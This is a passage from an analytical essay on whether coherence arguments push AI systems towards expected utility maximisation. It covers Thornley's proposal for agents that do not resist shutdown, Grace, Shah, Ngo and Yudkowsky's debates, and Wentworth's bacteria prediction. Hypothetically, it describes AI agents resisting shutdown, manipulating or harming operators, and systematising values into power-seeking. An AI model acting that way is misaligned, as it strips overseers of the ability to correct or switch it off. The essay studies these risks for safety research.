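The third claim fails for the reason Shah gave, which is that any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales concludes that the argument needs assumptions about which utility functions an AI is likely to have. One might justify these by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple goals. But the argument loses much of its original appeal because it needs such assumptions.

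Bales still thinks a weaker argument can survive, on which exploitation may push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, particularly in situations that they often meet and in which someone is likely to exploit them. He recommends using the expected utility model alongside others, including game theory and informal ideas about goals. He also wonders whether, once we knew enough about an AI's goals to make the model informative, we would learn more from the goals than from the model.

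### An agent that doesn't mind when it is switched off

Thornley cares whether incomplete preferences can be stable because such preferences might help people keep control of AI. He set out the idea in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) and developed it in the 2025 paper. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that does useful work but never resists being switched off.

It is difficult to keep an agent with complete preferences neutral about being switched off. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one. If the long life gets even slightly better, the agent will prefer it and have a reason to resist being switched off, and if the short life gets slightly better, the agent will have a reason to switch itself off. It has no reason to do either only when it values the two lives exactly equally, which will rarely happen. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between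 the two lives, small improvements to either one don't create a preference.

Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the agent's own life, the series of states and actions up to shutdown, and not a whole history of the world. An agent that cares about paperclips would prefer a ten-day life with more paperclips to one with fewer, but it would have no preference between any ten-day life and any twenty-day life, however many paperclips each contained. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

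Under this definition, the agent might pick at random between a plan in which people press the shutdown button and a plan in which they don't, and then defend its choice against its operators. Wentworth had already raised this worry with Petersen. Petersen replied that other parts of Thornley's proposal would prevent this, though he had not yet worked out how his own rule would affect an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions.

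Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces such a choice. It can't be certain when it will be shut down, so whatever it does, it will give some probability to every possible length of life. Here he uses a coherence argument himself, though one about beliefs. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind, and it might accept absurd bets against that length. Resisting shutdown therefore only makes long lives more likely, rather than replacing a short life with a long one.

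He then adds a principle he expects competent agents to satisfy. If an ice cream shop gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay the assistant a dollar to make one of them more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely.

Thornley's main example is an agent that wants paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown:

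| | Shut down early | Shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips calculates 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the shutdown is early, and 3 instead of 2 if it is late. It therefore allows shutdown, even though it cares only about paperclips.

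The proof assumes that resisting shutdown uses up resources and brings no other benefit. If the agent could get extra paperclips straight away by disabling the button, and had no other way to get them, resisting would be better in both columns and the proof would no longer rule out resistance. Thornley's case therefore depends partly on how often the assumption holds.

The finished agent would still be close to the ideal agent. Every choice it faced in practice would be between lotteries that include the same lengths of life, so Thornley says its preferences would be complete once it was deployed. With some further conditions, it would maximise expected utility as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. This makes the proposal less vulnerable to the objection that incomplete agents are bound to be less capable, because the agent gives up very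 little apart from its interest in its own survival.

Thornley proposes training such agents by giving them a lower reward if they keep choosing lives of the same length, while preventing them from observing or remembering the lengths they chose before. Their best strategy is then to choose the length at random. He and his co-authors tested the method on simple reinforcement learning agents, and he reports that it worked well. Those agents are far simpler than the ones he worries about, which would understand what the shutdown button does and might already have goals of their own before this training begins.

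## Would weak goals grow into strong ones?

Thornley and Petersen showed that an incoherent agent needn't lose out, and Shah used the example of a twitching robot to show that any behaviour fits some utility function. We can't infer much from either result about what is likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that people had read too much into Shah's point. Coherence arguments can matter without ruling out any behaviour if they make some kinds of behaviour more probable than others. On her view they describe an incentive, which agents and their makers can respond to without having heard of the theory behind it.

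Her argument depends on a distinction between behaviour and the preferences that produce it. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple are happily spending time together. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the arguing couple to settle the matter eventually and drive off. The twitching robot could be like either couple. If it wants to make exactly those twitches, it has no reason to change, but if it twitches because it has conflicting urges, it may have a reason to sort them out, which would change its behaviour. The argument requires a machine to have preferences distinct from its behaviour, and Ngo objected that nobody can yet say what those would be.

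Grace thinks the incentive could affect an AI in three ways. The agent might reform its own preferences, its designers or its training might make it more coherent, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She works out only the first in detail and expects the others to be similar.

### An agent that reforms itself

Her example is a program called Assistant-Bot, which buys things for its user. It offers $5 a week for a gym membership, agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that seems worse than the one it could have had for $5. If the program just wants its user to have a good membership and plenty of money, but weighs these wishes differently each time it compares them, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to stop.

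Grace expects an agent that reforms itself to end up much as it was, but with less internal conflict. She imagines an agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin or to want some exact sequence of red and blue balls. Thornley would probably call this range of prices a preferential gap, which an agent can keep without being worse off, so the gym membership is the stronger example.

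She also thinks that reform will usually make an agent more goal-directed, because conflict wastes effort. Two people who take turns driving to different places won't get far in any direction. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. An AI that starts out caring about ordinary things such as money or clicks will therefore probably end up pursuing them more shrewdly, and very few starting points would lead it to become the twitching robot.

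AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page that Grace also wrote, lists the conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be difficult if the inconsistency lies in how all its preferences fit together. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve its attention. The agent must also be able to change its preferences and must treat the loss as a reason to change them. An agent might pay to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. Because it approved of every trade, it could infer that losing money in this way is good.

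The page concludes that some pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still choose inconsistently between Allais's gambles. Grace is cautious about generalizing from this, since computers have quickly managed things that took humans a very long time, and hypocrisy may benefit social animals.

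### Training and competition

Designers can have a reason to correct an agent even when the agent has no reason to correct itself. Suppose an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. This preference is odd but not incoherent. If its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better. The owner will want to change the AI for much the same reason that an agent might want to change itself.

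In *Agency and Coherence*, David Udell quotes a simple illustration of Yudkowsky's claim that training removes waste. An agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Rewarding the agent for having more fruit would tend to discourage such trades.

Udell describes how selection could do the same to things that don't understand what they are doing. He imagines a population of replicators, which make copies of themselves, each with a random set of reflexes. A reflex turns one situation into another with a certain probability. Suppose replicators that reach food leave more copies. One has reflexes that take it from open ground to a path, and from the path to the food. Another goes back and forth between open ground and the path. The second leaves fewer copies, so after enough generations most of the population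 will have reflexes that take them to the food without doubling back. Selection also works against reflexes that reach the food by an unreliable route when a better one exists.

Competition increases the pressure to become coherent. Without other agents around, an incoherent agent meets traps only by chance, but coherent agents will seek it out and take its resources. Udell notes that developers generally train AI models in isolation, without rivals trying to exploit them. He expects the pressure to be weaker in that setting, but thinks it will still add up over enough training.

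As Bales noted, the benefits of coherence also have to outweigh its drawbacks. One of Udell's commenters compared an agent that never makes an incoherent step with one that does so 1 per cent of the time but takes 1 per cent less time per step, and calculated that the faster agent wins on average if the task has no more than 68 steps. This fits a race in which a single mistake means losing, because the chance of getting through 68 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5 per cent, and a 69th step brings it just below half. So a small gain in speed can be more useful than perfect coherence on short tasks, at least until someone appears who can exploit the mistakes.

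The replicators do not acquire long-range goals in this process. The successful ones have reflexes that lead to food, and if we put the food somewhere unfamiliar they might walk straight past it. Selection removes a cycle only if replicators actually get into it and it affects how many copies they leave. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a similar machine made of a huge number of rules such as "if your body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house very reliably, but it wouldn't tend to make itself more coherent unless some of its rules happened to lead it to change itself. Even an agent that does pursue a goal may have no use for power if the goal is short-term. Someone who only wants to win the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't leave to earn money to invest in playing better chess.

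Customers may also prefer AI systems that are far from maximising anything. If it is hard to specify a utility function correctly, a machine that relentlessly pursues the one it is given will often do things its user dislikes. Grace compares these customers to employers, who would often rather have staff who follow the rules than staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. She expects the market to favour systems that are goal-directed enough to be useful, but not so much that the side effects outweigh the benefits to the user. Those systems could still be too goal-directed for the good of everyone else, who will bear some of the harm.

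### What Grace and Shah agreed on

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which argument he was attacking. He thought the usual coherence argument was fine if we assume from the start that an agent cares about fairly simple things. He was objecting to the claim that a superintelligent agent must care about something because the principles of rationality require it.

Grace then distinguished two senses of having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, so that its decisions maximise expected utility. In these terms, the case for alarm is that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals, and that anything which weakly has goals has a reason to become something that strongly has them. Shah agreed that the argument from weak goals to strong ones made sense, but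 he thought there was much less support for the claim that an intelligent machine would have even weak goals.

In his view, whether a machine cares about anything depends on how people build it. He gave expert systems, which answer questions using stored knowledge and rules, as an example of a technology that might have led to very capable AI without goals. He also questioned whether GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, cared about anything. That doubt seems harder to maintain about later AI assistants. Ngo suggests thinking of ChatGPT as balancing values such as obedience, brevity and kindness when it decides how to follow instructions. Balancing values in this way would probably count as having weak goals.

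They also left open how strong the pressure is. Grace pictured a scale of goal-directedness, with a force that pushes agents up it but probably doesn't act on those at the very bottom. The force might become strong as soon as an agent has any goals, or it might stay weak until the agent is close to a perfect maximiser. Shah said he didn't know either. If the force is weak over most of the scale, an AI could remain about as inconsistent as people are for as long as anyone uses it.

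Shah was also less interested in coherence than in how a system makes decisions. He worried about an AI that considers many plans, predicts their consequences, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. Some of the best-scoring plans may involve taking power away from people. An AI that only predicted the consequences of plans and explained them to humans would still be very useful, and making its predictions more consistent wouldn't make it much more likely to take over the world.

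### A cheap patch

One of Grace's commenters suggested that an agent might respond to a money pump by blocking only that pump. The pizza customer with circular preferences could adopt a rule against paying for the same swap twice. The rule would take little effort and prevent most of the loss, but her preferences would still be circular. Becoming fully coherent would probably take much more effort, and she would have less reason to do it once the rule had stopped most of the loss.

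An attempt at a real repair can fail too. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It does this by lowering the value it gives oranges, so it now prefers bananas to oranges. It still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks repairs like this are probably rarer than ones that help, but she doesn't know.

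Yudkowsky's example of the apples and oranges suggests an answer to the worry about patches. He thinks that training makes each of an agent's many small habits consistent with its neighbours, and that together they can approximate a utility function even though no part of the agent enforces one. Similarly, a person can reason correctly through a long piece of arithmetic without checking each statement against every number. A patch against one money pump does little by itself, but for an agent that has met thousands of different pumps, one consistent set of values may be simpler than thousands of separate rules. This is plausible if the agent is trained on many different tasks in which inconsistency hurts performance, but patches would be enough for an agent that keeps meeting the same few traps.

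### Would it take the pill?

Some agents may not want to become more coherent. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, by the pseudonymous DragonGod, relies on shard theory, the idea that an agent's values are influences on its decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate. Mammals enjoy play and friendship for their own sake, even though these probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. DragonGod argues that such an animal doesn't maximise a single fixed utility function, and that AI systems that learn from rewards won't either. DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether AI systems become more coherent as developers scale them up. Researchers have since begun to run some.

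DragonGod also asks whether you would take a pill that turned you into an expected utility maximiser with one simple utility function. DragonGod would refuse because the pill would destroy most of what they now value. They think an AI with values of this kind would refuse too.

Values that depend on context can be coherent, like those of the AI with a special taste for red balls on Tuesdays, but they can still conflict over time. Someone who saves carefully at work and spends freely in shops may waste a lot of effort undoing her own plans, so she has a reason to compromise with herself. According to one reply to the essay, we should expect agents to resolve conflicts like this over whatever they care about most, but not to become maximisers in general, since that would mean changing themselves in ways that go against their existing preferences.

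Another critic asked about smaller pills. DragonGod was willing to take one that edited a value if that value interfered with others DragonGod endorsed more on reflection. The critic thought this would make a person more coherent, and asked where a long series of such pills would lead. An agent might accept a hundred small changes that it would have rejected as a single large one. But it would need to approve of every step, so it could stop well short of a simple utility function.

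An agent could also refuse the pill and build a maximiser instead. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence directly, and that people find them through search processes such as training, which produce values that depend on context. The critic replied that someone could put a capable mind found this way inside a loop that evaluates its plans against a fixed goal. The critic called this somewhat inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea, but saw no reason it would be impossible. This is close to the procedure that worried Shah, and it doesn't require the mind inside the loop to have coherent values of its own. The case against strong coherence is therefore more convincing as a forecast of how trained systems will develop than as a reason to think nobody will ever build a maximiser.

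### Ngo's value systematisation

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes another way for an AI's values to become coherent that doesn't involve money pumps. An agent systematises its values when it learns to represent them as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists systematised their beliefs in a similar way when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

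Ngo's clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism. Someone might begin with ordinary moral intuitions about honesty, kindness and freedom, and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. The new value covers many of the old ones and gives answers where they gave none, but it also commits the person to some conclusions that most people find hard to accept. Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, meaning preserving one's existing values and goals. He says that utilitarianism mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

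He expects an AI to learn a mixture of values early in training. These might include obedience, honesty, curiosity, a liking for new tools, and a habit of appearing trustworthy that people rewarded by mistake. An AI with all of these would mostly behave acceptably, since a serious betrayal would conflict with many of them. The danger is that it later finds a broader value that leaves out the good ones. For example, it could come to see satisfying its curiosity, getting new tools and stockpiling resources as examples of gaining power over the world. The process can also go well, for example if the AI comes to see obedience and human morality as examples of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting.

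Systematisation can produce an agent very different from the reformed agent Grace had in mind, which stays close to its starting point. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its results, and begins to lie when lying is useful. An agent with fifty separate values satisfies the coherence axioms as long as it trades them off consistently, but systematisation pushes it to replace them with a few simple ones. Shah and Bales had both said that the case for alarm needs some assumption about which utility functions an AI will have, and systematisation would be a reason to expect simple ones.

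Ngo expects simplicity partly because of how neural networks learn. Networks tend to find simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because simple solutions work better on new data. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network that has apparently stopped improving on its training examples suddenly gets much better at new ones if training continues. The usual explanation is that the network has replaced a complicated solution with a simpler one. Ngo sums up his idea as "grokking values". An AI that has to describe and justify its intentions before it acts might also come to favour intentions that are quick to explain.

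A commenter asked why an agent would accept this. If it cares about three things and discovers a fourth that sums them up, it can use the fourth as a quick guide while still caring about the original three. Someone who wants a gear to turn once a minute doesn't change her mind when she learns what the whole machine is for. Ngo answered that most values are less well defined than that. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed up with their religious beliefs. After Darwin, they realised the old idea didn't quite make sense. Similarly, someone who cares about honesty may have no settled view of what counts as lying until she has a broader theory. The commenter and Ngo each seem right about their own examples. If so, an AI would be more likely to systematise its vague values than its precise ones, and the values people most want it to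 keep, such as honesty and kindness, are among the vaguest.

Ngo admits that all this is very speculative. The evidence from people is also limited, because they mostly systematise their morals and seldom feel an urge to systematise their tastes in food. One commenter suggested that even systematising ethics is mainly a habit of educated Westerners, who learned it from science. An AI might pick up the habit from their writing, but it would then come from the training data, and we couldn't expect it of every intelligent agent.

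Taken to an extreme, systematisation would produce an AI that cares only about something like making as many copies as possible of a particular molecular shape. Yudkowsky calls this a squiggle maximiser, his newer name for the paperclip maximiser. Ngo has argued that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs could converge on such a goal, but he has also given reasons for doubt. An AI that cared at all about its current values would see maximising squiggles as alien and try to avoid acquiring that goal. Early general AIs may be more conservative than people about systematising their values, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. An AI also thinks in concepts at many scales, so "maximising power" might be about as simple for it as any goal about molecules, and human flourishing might not be much more complicated. Training can even make values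 narrower. An AI that values resources in general may end up valuing just money if it is then trained only on tasks where money is the sole resource.

But an agent that learns can't always keep its old goals unchanged. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo imagines a medieval believer who wants above all for his soul to reach heaven. He then becomes much more intelligent and concludes that neither souls nor heaven exist. He could give up the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. If he insisted on keeping it, he would have to base his actions on ever more convoluted guesses about what would be best if God existed after all.

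## Is expected utility a deep theory of intelligence?

Ngo's objection to Grace was part of a broader complaint that he didn't know what it would mean for a real mind to maximise expected utility, and doubted that anyone else did. Grace had suggested that a preference might be whatever tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others in many circumstances. But that is another description of behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo thought cognitive science was too immature to offer anything better.

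Yudkowsky thought expected utility was one of the few things people know about intelligence in general. Ngo accepted the theorems behind it, but doubted that they described anything we could find in a real mind. In 2021 the two spent many hours trying to find out why they disagreed.

### Health points

Ngo compared expected utility to the health points that characters have in many video games. Injuries take points away, and a character with none left dies. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, for example that having more of them is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so they must have something like health points too. Ngo thought expected utility was similarly interesting to reason about in some formal settings and clearly related to something important in the real world, but that nobody understood the relation well. He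 worried that people who say "expected utility maximisation" when they mean "goal-directedness" make their arguments look stronger than they are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, loved the analogy but thought it could support the other side. Suppose someone proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first is to give each patient a number of health points. Similar injuries remove a similar number of points from everyone, so a bullet in the thigh always removes five, and anyone who reaches zero very probably dies. The proof would be a huge advance in medicine, even though it wouldn't explain what damage is.

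Ngo agreed that health points could help doctors set priorities, much as economists use utilities. But he worried about a doctor who tries to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. A healthy liver depends on its cells, tissues, chemistry and role in digestion, and health points aren't defined at that level of detail. Similarly, someone who designs an AI by thinking about utilities may neglect concepts, instincts and desires, and how these work together.

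One commenter hoped to improve the theory by allowing only utility functions that make sense given how minds work. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had tried to translate the mind's concepts into formal mathematics and had failed badly. He meant this as a reason for caution rather than a decisive objection. The commenter thought the translation might be easier for someone who only wanted to understand behaviour rather than build anything.

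Kokotajlo and Ngo could both be right, since a concept can work at one level of detail and fail at another. Yudkowsky's forecast is about what a capable AI will do, not how its parts work, so it is more like setting priorities among patients than designing a liver. But health points help Kokotajlo's doctors because the same bullet takes five points from every patient, and someone would have to learn that by studying patients, since no theorem could show it. For utilities, the equivalent discovery would be that numbers estimated from some of an agent's choices also predict its other choices.

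### Deep and shallow patterns

Ngo and Yudkowsky held two long text conversations on 5 and 8 September 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. Ngo hoped that people could build AI systems that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less inclined to act on it. Such systems might help make AI safe before anyone built a dangerous system. His first example was an AI that becomes far better than any human at proving theorems but has no goals about the world outside mathematics.

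Yudkowsky thought a system like that was possible, but he also thought Ngo was underestimating how much different tasks have in common. Humans do mathematics with abilities that evolved for things like making stone axes and outwitting each other, so an AI that learned mathematics in an equally general way might also be able to make tools and manipulate people. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. People could perhaps make it refuse to drive blue ones, but just leaving blue cars out of its training wouldn't make it unable to drive them.

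Yudkowsky called the general methods that carry over in this way deep problem-solving patterns. Shallow patterns are regularities that a system memorises from many examples, and they fail on cases unlike those examples. He thought GPT-3 relied on a vast number of shallow patterns, and suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to produce AGI.

Neither man defined the distinction exactly, but they agreed that a rough test is to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a future model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still not know the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He admitted that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, had shown these abilities to be quite close together. The test is useful, but it measures how widely an ability applies, so a system could pass it in every branch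 of mathematics and still have no goals.

Ngo also gave reasons to think humans are a misleading example. Parents can't pass on what they know through their genes, so children need a general ability to learn it all again, while a neural network can store much of it directly. Humans also evolved under constant pressure to survive and compete, which isn't true of an AI that trains on mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed with both points. He also agreed that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Someone who didn't know that the brain has separate areas for sight and hearing would probably assume that any mind with one sense must have the other.

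The car example is persuasive because we already know that a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it. We know much less about what proving theorems has in common with seeking power. Yudkowsky said that he had never found a good way to explain this, and that people might have to work through many exercises before they could see it.

### What makes a plan work?

Yudkowsky's second argument is about plans, not the minds that make them. He used "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions because of the outcomes they lead to, which is different from the ethical theory of that name. A cat, for example, can start in many different positions and catch a mouse from most of them, partly because of what its brain does at the time and partly because evolution and experience have shaped its habits.

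Soares restated the argument in notes after the second conversation. Suppose a plan for starting a company would make its owner rich almost every time, whatever competitors do. The plan must include ways to notice obstacles and get around them, even if it came from a machine with no desires. Yudkowsky had tried to make the same point by asking people to imagine a broken time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The time machine has no mind, but it would still be extremely dangerous.

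Soares then argued that a plan works only to the extent that its steps reinforce each other in serving a consistent set of aims. In a bad plan, some steps undo others, like the trades of apples and oranges that leave a trader with less fruit. He compared planning to mapping a maze. The map may have mistakes, but it is accurate only to the extent that its maker drew walls in response to evidence of real walls. The theorems don't specify which aims a plan will serve.

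This also suggests why a powerful planner might resist being switched off. To reach a distant goal under uncertainty, it has to correct for whatever pushes it off course, including an operator who tries to switch it off. People therefore want a planner that overcomes nearly every obstacle but still lets them switch it off.

Ngo suggested a system that describes the best plan for a hypothetical situation and doesn't try to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and might be somewhat safer, but said most of the danger would return if someone gave the system the real world as its hypothetical situation and carried out the answer. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that devoted 99 per cent of its effort to the problem and 1 per cent to manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to design microscopic machines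 would be lethal if it used even 1 per cent of its time to think about how to kill its operators.

The argument gives good reason to think that a plan must correct itself to succeed against many obstacles. Expected utility maximisation requires more than self-correction. John Wentworth, in comments on the conversations, distinguished coherence from consequentialism and said either can occur without much of the other. An agent with plenty of resources can reach its goal while wasting most of them. An agent can also avoid waste without complete preferences, as Thornley and Petersen later showed. Thornley's proposed agent would pursue paperclips competently without giving anything up to prevent its own shutdown. Yudkowsky was right that this combination wouldn't appear by default, but it doesn't seem contrary to the nature of planning.

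They also disagreed about how soon this would matter. Ngo pointed out that people vary greatly in their goals and in how rigidly they follow rules, and thought the first AI systems to surpass people might be just as irregular. Yudkowsky thought these irregularities already begin to fade among the most intelligent humans, citing von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility. Ngo later called this one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's case. It does seem weak, because a few brilliant people are little evidence of a trend, and another commenter noted that some people mainly want to help or respect others and have few ambitions for the world.

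### What has the theory predicted?

In a third conversation on 14 September, Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. He accepted that it could explain many things people already knew. But people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits old evidence, and he thought testing predictions was almost the only reliable protection against this.

Yudkowsky first answered that evolution trained humans to run around on the savannah, and they also went to the moon. He added that the theory predicts that people will want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. If a regulation stops someone from making money, the theory predicts that he will look for a way round it. Ngo objected that everyone knew these things already. Yudkowsky compared this to dismissing evolutionary psychology because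 its prediction that people enjoy sex is common sense. Without evolution, he said, there would be no reason for organisms to enjoy sex rather than, say, rolling down hills.

He did make one prediction about AI, that a large network trained until it can solve many new kinds of problem will tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on possible futures. He expected it to then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. The prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, but nobody had confirmed it, and Ngo was asking for past successes.

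Yudkowsky asked what the notion of probability had ever predicted. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that, by that standard, he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory, including methods for deciding when to stop searching for something better. He thought this was an easy victory that had little to do with what would appear inside an AI. A commenter wondered whether the successes of reinforcement learning should count, since it trains systems to get as much reward as possible on average. Those successes show that expected utility is useful to engineers. But it describes the goal of the training, and the trained system may have a different goal or none in particular.

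In a later comment, Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it led astronomers to discover Neptune. Probability theory and calculus are tools for reasoning, and it would have been odd to ask Newton what valuable objects calculus had produced before letting him apply it to planets. Yudkowsky thought the right question was how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction.

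Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few special cases. When Yudkowsky said that something followed from his idea of consequentialism, Ngo couldn't tell whether it did, much as he wouldn't be able to tell if the financier George Soros said that something followed from "reflexivity", his theory of markets. Asking how expected utility was wrong about AI seemed to him a little like asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money also "flows". He admitted that this was an exaggeration, since he thought there was something important in the idea of consequentialism. He wanted predictions for the same reason people ask each other to bet, which is to find out whether someone has a definite view.

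Yudkowsky's distinction is a good one, and it explains how the theorems can be certain while their application to AI is not. But his forecast is about the world, so it needs the same kind of support as a claim about planets. One later reader defended him by saying that most correct theories mainly unify what people already know rather than make amazing new predictions. Unification counts in a theory's favour, but less so if the theory could have fit the opposite facts just as easily.

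### The comparison with thermodynamics

In the earlier conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed why people keep proposing ways around consequentialism. Yudkowsky compared arguing with these people to arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each refutation with a more complicated design and don't see why the laws of thermodynamics should apply to an engine unlike the ones in their textbook.

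Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of every heat engine, whether it uses steam or petrol. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40 per cent, of that heat into work. Yudkowsky wanted coherence arguments to support similarly general claims about minds.

One commenter argued that some theories are so well founded that nobody who understands them can imagine them being false. Conservation of energy, for example, follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, so we can't remove it without changing those laws. The commenter therefore wanted Ngo to identify a feature of AI that breaks the argument, instead of complaining that the theory lacked predictions. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong person. People have also claimed deep connections between AGI and capitalism, or between intelligence and ethics, and nobody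 has to accept these claims just because they haven't been refuted. Another commenter said that bad theories of this kind soon run into counterexamples. For example, an AI that killed everyone would end capitalism rather than be its next stage. Ngo answered that a believer could say, as Marx did, that capitalism contains the seeds of its own destruction.

The comparison with thermodynamics fails in two important ways. First, we can measure heat and work without assuming that the 40 per cent limit is correct, so we would notice an engine that exceeded it, but we usually estimate utilities from the same behaviour that we want them to explain. Second, Yudkowsky said repeatedly that his view rules out very little. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. No textbook would help them build a perpetual motion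 machine. His claim is about which minds present methods are likely to find first, so it depends on the methods. He acknowledged the difference in confidence, saying that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would just tell people that they couldn't build the thing, and there would be no debate.

Ngo also thought Yudkowsky had trusted a big abstraction too much before. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that AI could become enormously capable by repeatedly improving itself, and was then surprised by how far systems got without doing so. Yudkowsky replied that the idea hadn't failed, because something else had happened first. Ngo said the original argument had needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would make the abstraction much less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. His argument about expected utility needs the same premise. Even if that argument is true of the most powerful minds,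 the first dangerous systems may depend mainly on something else.

### The bacteria prediction

When a commenter asked for a nontrivial prediction, Wentworth offered one about bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane material and other supplies, and it can often turn one into another. Whether it is useful to turn A into B or B into A depends on which is scarce. But if the bacterium does both at once, it may burn energy and end up with what it started with, so Wentworth predicted that it will suppress one of the two reactions.

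He then generalised this to any number of reactions. At any given time, we should be able to assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of energy, E, and that turning B back into A releases no usable energy. If the cell runs both reactions, the values have to satisfy:

V(B) ≥ V(A) + V(E)

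V(A) ≥ V(B)

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≥ V(E), which is impossible if energy is worth anything to the cell. This is the same calculation as for the traveller's round trip, but it is more convincing here because a molecule of A has no memories of having been B, and we know independently that bacteria need energy. The prediction could also be false, since no law of physics prevents a cell from wasting energy as heat.

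The values can also reveal less obvious waste. Suppose a cell makes one B from two As, one C from each B, and one A from each C. Each step might look reasonable, but the full cycle turns two As into one. Together, the steps require V(A) to be at least twice V(A), which is impossible if V(A) is positive.

So far this involves only utility. For expected utility, Wentworth considered organisms that store resources such as fat. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism may face next, with the same weights for every resource. Suppose fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, while iron is worth 1 in a famine and 5 in times of plenty. An organism that treats stored fat as worth 4 is giving famine a weight of one quarter, because 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2 = 4. It should then also treat stored iron as worth 4, because 1/4 × 1 +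 3/4 × 5 = 4. If it instead treats stored iron as worth 2, it is giving famine a weight of three quarters, so no single set of weights fits both the fat and the iron.

Wentworth said he had seen no experiments on whether these predictions hold, and nobody in the discussion supplied any. Biochemists have long known about the simplest case, since they call such loops futile cycles and have studied the controls that cells use to limit them. Biologists often model a cell by calculating how it would run its reactions if it were growing as fast as its supplies allowed. Such a model can predict growth well without showing that one set of values fits everything the cell does, or that the weights on future environments are consistent.

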